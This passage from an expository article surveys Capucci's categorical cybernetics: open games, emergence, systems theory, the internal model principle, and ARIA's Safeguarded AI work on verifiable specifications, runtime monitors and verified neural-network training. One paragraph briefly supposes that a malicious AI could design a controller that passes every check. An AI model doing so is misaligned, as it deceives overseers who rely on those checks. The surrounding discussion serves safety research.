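In categorical terms, the map that combines the separate pieces of feedback is invertible for gradients but not for payoff functions. Capucci considers this the source of "the many interesting phenomena" in non-cooperative games. If the modeller treats the two players as a single controller, the players receive the whole payoff table and can consider changing strategies together. Applying the Nashator breaks up this coalition. There is no standard map in the other direction, because partners must first agree how to share what they earn.

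Capucci also applies the comparison to learning, using the example of competitive gradient descent, a training method that Florian Schaefer and Anima Anandkumar published in 2019. Like the Nashator, its way of combining gradients isn't invertible. The resulting learners behave like competitors, and the method suits generative adversarial networks, where two networks are trained towards opposite goals. Capucci is explaining an existing method here and reports no new one.

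He wrote that the ideas were "not fully formed yet" and named three follow-up projects, including one to compute the equilibria of a large game from those of its parts in a principled way. By December 2025, Capucci listed categorical game theory on his homepage as dormant research, with its foundations "almost done". Other researchers have continued the work. *A Category Theoretic Approach to Approximate Game Theory* (2025) extends selection functions and open games to approximate equilibria, in which players could still gain slightly by changing strategy. The Institute for Categorical Cybernetics also published a post rebuilding the 2021 category of selection functions with dependent types, so that it has all colimits (general ways of gluing objects together).

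### When the whole does more than its parts

Capucci opened his May 2023 essay, *A personal prospect of categorical cybernetics*, by asking what exactly the subject is. In the slides for a talk five months earlier, he had split a similar question into what a cybernetic system is made of and what it does. Category theory suits the first part because it specifies how parts of a system join. The second part raises the chief objection to compositional mathematics, that the behaviour of a whole often can't be deduced from the behaviour of its parts.

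A river with three bridges runs through an imaginary town. On the west bank, one path leads from a house to bridge 1 and another joins bridges 2 and 3. On the east bank, one path joins bridges 1 and 2 and another leads from bridge 3 to an office. Someone can walk from the house to the office by going east over bridge 1, back west over bridge 2 and east again over bridge 3. A surveyor of the west bank, using only the paths on that bank, reports that the house connects only to bridge 1. A surveyor of the east bank, doing the same there, reports that only bridge 3 connects to the office. The two reports have no bridge in common, so combining them misses the route.

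The mathematical version of this zig-zag is in Hedges (2022), in *Emergent effects and contextual behaviours in categorical systems theory*. If B(f) and B(g) are the possible behaviours of two systems, and fg is the system they form together, then

B(f)B(g) ⊆ B(fg)

The whole can have every behaviour predicted from its parts, but it may also have others, which Hedges defines as emergent. In the town example, no route to work is predicted from the parts, but the whole town has one. Hedges also mentions high-frequency electronics, where signals can jump between components that are close together on a board but not connected in the circuit diagram.

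Capucci replies that category theory can characterise emergence "very precisely", as the failure of a constraint to be invertible. In Hedges's formula, the constraint is the inclusion from left to right, which is invertible only if the two sides are equal. The Nashator similarly isn't invertible, because nobody can reconstruct the full table of payoffs from the two pieces the players receive. Capucci attributes the peculiar behaviour of games to this loss of information, which makes outcomes that benefit everyone harder to reach as the number of players grows.

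This reply locates the problem but doesn't solve it, because knowing that the two sides differ isn't enough to identify the missing behaviours or predict them. Capucci lists both as tasks still to do, the first with tools inspired by cohomology (a branch of mathematics that measures obstructions). This topic is also among his dormant research.

On the Category Theory Zulip, Hedges had posed the first task as a "grand challenge" to the field. Eigil Rischel tried homology, a close relative of cohomology, on the zig-zag. To apply it, he first had to include connections between points on the same side, which left nothing to explain. The surveyors could do the same by reporting which bridges each bank connects. This works well for the town, but the surveyors have to know what to add to their reports. Hedges concluded that he needed a harder example. Decent ones were surprisingly hard to think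 of, which he took as a hint that his abstraction might not be a good one. His 2022 slides still list compelling examples as the most important thing missing.

Open games avoid the problem of emergence by giving each part a context that contains the rest of the game, but this requires much more computation. When behaviours compose exactly, a computer can usually analyse each part once and combine the results, in a time that grows in proportion to the size of the system. In a game, each player's acceptable moves have to be worked out again for every combination of moves by the others. Twenty players with two options each have more than a million combinations. Open games make Nash equilibria compositional without providing an efficient way to find them, which Hedges calls "the fundamental bamboozle of open games". An efficient way would imply that P = NP, meaning that every problem whose answers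 can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Most computer scientists believe this is false.

Hedges had worked on applying open games to language since *Towards Functorial Language-Games* (2018). In the CyberCat Institute's *Mathematics for Governance Design* (2024), he admits that people must make the game for each word by hand, which "will not scale beyond the tiniest of toy examples". The only plan had been to make enough of these games to fine-tune a language model "and hope for the best".

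At the Edinburgh workshop on governance, Hedges saw a possible way to turn text into games using institutional grammar, a method that social scientists use to break rules into standard components, such as who must do what and under which conditions. Researchers had already connected it to simulations of interacting agents, and Hedges expected that going from simulations to games would not be much harder. If he is right, modellers could turn regulations and constitutions into games without starting from individual words. Most other kinds of text don't consist of rules, so modellers would still have to make games for their words by hand.

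## 2023 to 2026: internal models and the specification of AI systems

By the end of 2025 Capucci had set aside games, emergence and dependent optics. In a December 2025 copy of his homepage, he lists a general theory of systems, a logic of quantities, and the basic structures of cybernetics as his active topics. He calls the last of these his main focus and says he pursues it through systems theory, so his method has changed more than his subject.

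### Joining systems and comparing them

Capucci's work on games was mostly about how pieces join. Scientists and engineers also need to compare systems, for example to replace a detailed model with a simpler one. Double categorical systems theory covers both joining and comparing systems. David Jaz Myers, now at the research institute Topos Research UK, laid its foundations, and Capucci has been developing it with him.

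Suppose two neighbouring rooms each have a thermostat, in a house that loses no heat outdoors. Each room's interface has one output, its temperature, and one input, the temperature next door. At each step, a heater adds 2 degrees if its room is below 20, and 1 degree passes from the warmer room to the colder one. Connecting each room's output to the other's input makes a single system. If the rooms start at 17 and 21 degrees, the first gains 3 and the second loses 1, so both reach 20 and stay there.

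A more detailed model of each room might include a meter that counts the steps when the heater is on. Ignoring the meter is a map from the detailed model to the simple one, because running the detailed model for one step and then ignoring the meter gives the same temperature as ignoring the meter first and then running the simple model for one step.

Some simplifications fail this test. Suppose a model records only whether a room is cold (below 20 degrees) or warm. Next to a warm room, a room at 15 degrees rises to 18 and is still cold, but one at 17 rises to 20 and becomes warm. The model has a single "cold" state, which can lead to both results only if the model is nondeterministic, meaning that it allows several possible next states. *Nondeterministic Behaviours in Double Categorical Systems Theory* (2025) extends the theory to such systems, because earlier versions had trouble describing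 how they behave over time. The paper mentions safer AI as a possible application, though this is "still hypothetical at this stage".

A double category has two kinds of arrow, and squares that record when arrows of the two kinds are compatible. Here, one kind of arrow joins systems and the other maps between them. In the house example, a square guarantees that a modeller who can ignore the meter in each room separately can also ignore both meters in the joined system. Libkind and Myers point out in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (2025) that some earlier theories could compare only systems with identical interfaces, which excluded many useful maps, including those that describe steady states and the paths a system takes over time.

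Capucci announced in his 2022 talk that controlled systems need a third kind of arrow. In *Constructing triple categories of cybernetic processes*, Capucci and Myers (2023) explain that the Para construction can join controlled processes but not compare them. Their triple category has separate arrows for ordinary processes, controlled processes and maps between interfaces. A modeller could use it to ask whether a simplified thermostat controls a simplified house the same way the full thermostat controls the full house. It can also express Nash equilibria.

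Capucci and Myers (2024) then generalised Para in *Contextful Arrows via Wreath Products*, which treats a parameter as one kind of context, something extra that a map from A to B depends on. The same construction produces spans, which relate two objects through a third, and the Kleisli categories that computer scientists use for programs that read from their surroundings. It also yields proofs of several facts about Para that specialists had relied on as folklore, such as the conditions under which parametrised processes can run in parallel.

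### Does a good controller contain a model?

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Control theorists later proved versions of this, known as the internal model principle. Many cognitive scientists also think that brains contain models, but they usually mean Bayesian beliefs that change with the evidence. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025), Baltieri, Biehl, Capucci and a fourth author ask how the two ideas are related.

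They define a system as a set of states X, a set of inputs I and an update function X × I → X. A system M models X if there is a map from X to M that respects the updates and covers all of M's states and inputs. For systems with no inputs, this means that every state of M corresponds to at least one state of X, and that

μ(upd_X(x)) = upd_M(μ(x))

The house without its meters is a model of the house with them in this sense.

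As an example of control, suppose a greenhouse needs heating at night but not by day, and each step lasts half a day. Leaving the heater off at night makes the greenhouse cold at the next step, and leaving it on by day makes it hot. The controller measures only the temperature and chooses the heater setting for the next step. If the greenhouse is cold, the previous step was a night, so it is now day and the next step will be a night, and the controller chooses on. If the greenhouse is hot, the controller chooses off. If the temperature is right, the controller reverses the current setting.

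The classical result needs four assumptions, and the greenhouse satisfies them all.

| Assumption | In the greenhouse |
|---|---|
| The environment runs by itself, and the controller sees only the plant (the thing it controls) | Day and night alternate regardless of the heater, and the controller reads only the temperature |
| From any starting point, the system eventually reaches its target and stays there | The temperature is right within two days and remains so |
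| Once there, the controller doesn't need its input | The controller alternates between on and off |
| Each state of the environment then occurs with exactly one state of the whole system | The heater is always on at night and off by day |

The controller therefore models its environment, through a map that sends night to "on" and day to "off". Without the last assumption, Baltieri and colleagues still prove that the controller models the whole system, including itself. They consider this the stronger result because it assumes less. But it is nearly true by definition, since any part that runs without input is a model of the whole in their sense. They acknowledge that the definition allows trivial models, in which the part isn't connected to anything else, as with a clock on the greenhouse wall.

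They also question the third and fourth assumptions. A controller that has to correct random disturbances can never stop using its input, so it doesn't satisfy the third. They find the fourth hard to justify in practice.

The new theorem connects these models to Bayesian filtering, in which a reasoner tracks something hidden that changes over time. Beliefs here are sets of possibilities without probabilities. Suppose the greenhouse's environment also includes the day of the week, which the heater ignores. The controller's "on" state then corresponds to the belief that it is one of the seven nights, and "off" to one of the seven days. When the controller switches off, the belief changes from the nights to the days, as it should. Baltieri and colleagues prove that every model of a system without inputs has a consistent Bayesian interpretation of this kind.

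The reasoner in this interpretation is very simple. Its beliefs never overlap, and no observation changes them. Its picture of the world is also coarser than the world itself. Tuesday always follows Monday night, but in the interpretation any of the seven days could come next. The authors conclude that the Bayesian notion of a model is the more general of the two.

The result implies less about agents than the old slogan suggests, because the model is a map that an analyst defines from outside, and the controller may have no separate mechanism that represents the world. The greenhouse controller only changes a setting, which an analyst can interpret as a belief about the time of day. The same controller can have many other interpretations. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a capable AI agent must build an explicit model of its world, or what such an agent would want. It is useful in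 practice as a standard of proof. Anyone who attributes beliefs to a system should be able to give an interpretation that remains consistent as the system runs.

Even so, the paper has attracted interest in agent foundations, a branch of AI safety research that looks for the right definitions of terms such as "agent". In March 2026, Jonty Male listed it among the papers being discussed at a conference then taking place, in the Category Theory Zulip discussion *AI Alignment from a Category-Theoretic Point of View*. As of December 2025, Capucci's stated aim was a "model-free" internal model principle and an abstract account of good regulators.

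### The Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency, funded Capucci's work on the paper. He also takes part in two projects in ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the theory teams were to design languages for world models, specifications and proof certificates. For the two-room house, the world model is the set of rules for the temperatures, a specification might be that no room exceeds 25 degrees, and a certificate is an argument that the specification holds, which a computer can check quickly.

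The programme changed course in November 2025. It had set aside £18 million for a team to develop specialised AI that would use these tools, but its director, David Dalrymple, cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. He explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. The money went to the mathematical tools instead. Dalrymple has since become an adviser. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis of May 2026, makes cybersecurity the first application. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

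The change also affected the theory teams. John Baez reported in Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025) that all but a few were no longer part of the main project and could work on whatever they wanted. Myers's systems theory remained central, and Capucci was to co-write a 300-page account of the whole framework, due by September 2026. In August 2026 ARIA still listed 15 of its 22 theory projects as active, including both of Capucci's.

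### Certificates that compose

Capucci leads the smaller project, "Doubly Categorical Systems Logic: A theory of specification languages", which is about how to state what a system should do. It has a budget of just over £120,000. With ARIA's support, Capucci and Myers (2026) show in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* how to certify a large system from certificates for its parts.

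Their starting point is assume-guarantee reasoning, an established method in which each part promises something about its output as long as its input meets some condition. Let φ describe a part's safe states, α its assumption about inputs and γ its guarantee about outputs. If u updates the state and v produces the output, the certificate consists of two implications:

- φ(s) and α(i) imply φ(u(s, i))
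- φ(s) implies γ(v(s))

In the house, all three conditions can be "no more than 25 degrees". A room at or below 25 degrees stays there if the room next door is also at or below 25, because heat enters only from a warmer room and the heater is off above 19. Each room's guarantee is the other's assumption, so the whole house stays safe if both rooms start safe. Each guarantee depends only on the current state, so the argument proceeds one step at a time and isn't circular.

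Capucci and Myers observe that these two implications have the same form as the system itself, with an update and an output. A certified system is therefore a lens in a different category, and composing these lenses in the usual way also composes the certificates. A second rule transfers certificates along maps between systems. If the simple model of the house is safe, so is the detailed one with the meters, because ignoring the meters maps the detailed model to the simple one. The same framework covers systems with random behaviour, and continuous systems that engineers prove stable with Lyapunov functions (quantities that show a system is settling down).

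This approach takes less work than the one in Jade Master's post for the CyberCat Institute, which followed every route of influence through a network. Here the modeller checks each part and then the wiring. It is hard to find assumptions that are weak enough for neighbouring parts to satisfy and strong enough to be useful. If the modeller can't find any, the system may still be safe, but the method can't prove it. Capucci and Myers leave practical tools to future work.

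### A logic for training neural networks

Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey lead the larger project, "Quantitative Predicate Logic as a Foundation for Verified ML", which has more than £500,000 in funding. Capucci is a collaborator, and the project follows up his work on quantitative logic. The project aims to let engineers write a requirement once and use it both to train a neural network and to check the trained network. Ordinary logic isn't enough for this because it gives only true or false, and training needs a number that falls gradually as the network improves.

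The word "and" shows the problem. Suppose a network violates one requirement by 1 and another by 3. The obvious score for both together is the maximum, 3, but then training gets no signal about the smaller violation. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, use a softer version:

a ∩ b = (1/p) log(eᵖᵃ + eᵖᵇ)

With p = 1, the score is about 3.13. About 88% of the training signal goes to the larger violation and 12% to the smaller, so training can reduce both. As p grows, the score approaches the ordinary maximum.

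This involves a trade-off, because Varnai and Dimarogonas proved in 2020 that no such operation can have three desirable properties at once: sending a signal to both sides, giving the same result however the terms are grouped, and leaving a repeated requirement unchanged. Quantitative linear logic gives up the last, so when p = 1, stating a requirement twice raises a violation of 3 to about 3.69.

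Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026) supply the theory in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, using a logic in which proofs have degrees of validity. They show that the training loss matches the degree to which the requirement is provable. Earlier results mostly covered the case where the loss is exactly zero, which almost never happens in practice. The theorem applies only to requirements without "for all" or "there exists", but most requirements for neural networks are about all inputs of some kind. In 2024, Capucci had proposed interpreting these phrases as p-means, averages that can give extra weight to the worst cases. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls the idea promising. Under this interpretation, a network could score well despite a very rare failure, which may be acceptable for training but not for a safety guarantee.

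Flinkow and colleagues tested the logic on small images. In one experiment, they trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and to keep giving the right answer when each pixel changed by up to 0.2. They first attacked the networks with a program that searches for errors, then used a formal verifier, which proves that no error exists, finds one, or runs out of time. The figures are percentages averaged over five training runs.

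| Training method | Accuracy | Survived attack | Proved robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No logic | 97.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gödel logic | 97.5 | 94.7 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| DL2 | 97.1 | 70.4 | 10.4 | 26.4 |
| Quantitative linear logic | 96.1 | 67.7 | 46.0 | 30.0 |

The Gödel result shows that testing can miss errors. The attack found none around almost 95% of the images, but the verifier found errors around nearly all the images it checked. Quantitative linear logic did far better with slightly lower accuracy, though its 46% varied widely between runs. Its lead was smaller on a task with pictures of dice, and on a simpler robustness requirement it tied with a rival at 93.4%. The paper describes the experiments as "purely demonstrative", and the reason its logic works better is not yet fully understood.

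### Correct behaviour and good values

In the Zulip discussion, Baez described Safeguarded AI as "not exactly about 'AI alignment'", because its purpose is to let people tell an AI exactly what to do and check that it has done so. Alignment, in the sense of giving a system good values, is a different problem. A greenhouse controller can meet its temperature specification while wasting fuel, if nobody thought to limit fuel. A controller could also pass every check even if a malicious AI designed it, or fail because a well-meaning AI made a mistake.

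This separation is useful because the person who checks a proof doesn't have to trust the AI that found it. But people still have to decide what to ask for, and Ammann writes that they need to examine the specifications and assumptions carefully because trust now rests on them. The programme also funds research on whose preferences specifications should reflect. Ammann expects the amount of help AI can give to depend on how aligned and reliable the models are, so the programme still depends partly on alignment.

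Capucci isn't known to have published an opinion on the risks of advanced AI. His funding isn't evidence of one, because the mathematics is useful whatever someone believes about those risks. His homepage does recommend an essay on "the sorry state of scientific institutions" and the role language models "(don't)" play in it.

A more basic objection to the programme is that a proof applies to a model, and the model may be wrong. The proof that no room in the house exceeds 25 degrees assumes that heat comes only from the heaters and the room next door. If someone opens a window on a 35-degree day, a room can exceed 25 degrees even though the proof is correct.

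Ammann's thesis gives two partial answers. World models can include uncertainty, even where nobody knows the probabilities, so that a proof covers a range of possible conditions. A monitor can compare observations with the model while the system runs, and a backup controller can take over if the two disagree. In the house, the monitor would detect that a room at 25 degrees had warmed when it should not have. A monitor can only react after the model has started to fail, so it helps most where problems develop slowly and a safe fallback exists.

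The gap between model and reality is usually smaller for software, since a program's rules are written down in full. Ammann cites an earlier American defence programme whose formally verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks on real machines, one of them a helicopter. This is a good reason to begin with cybersecurity, but it is weaker evidence for power grids and clinical trials, which the later programme also intends to cover, because their models have to include weather, ageing equipment or patients.
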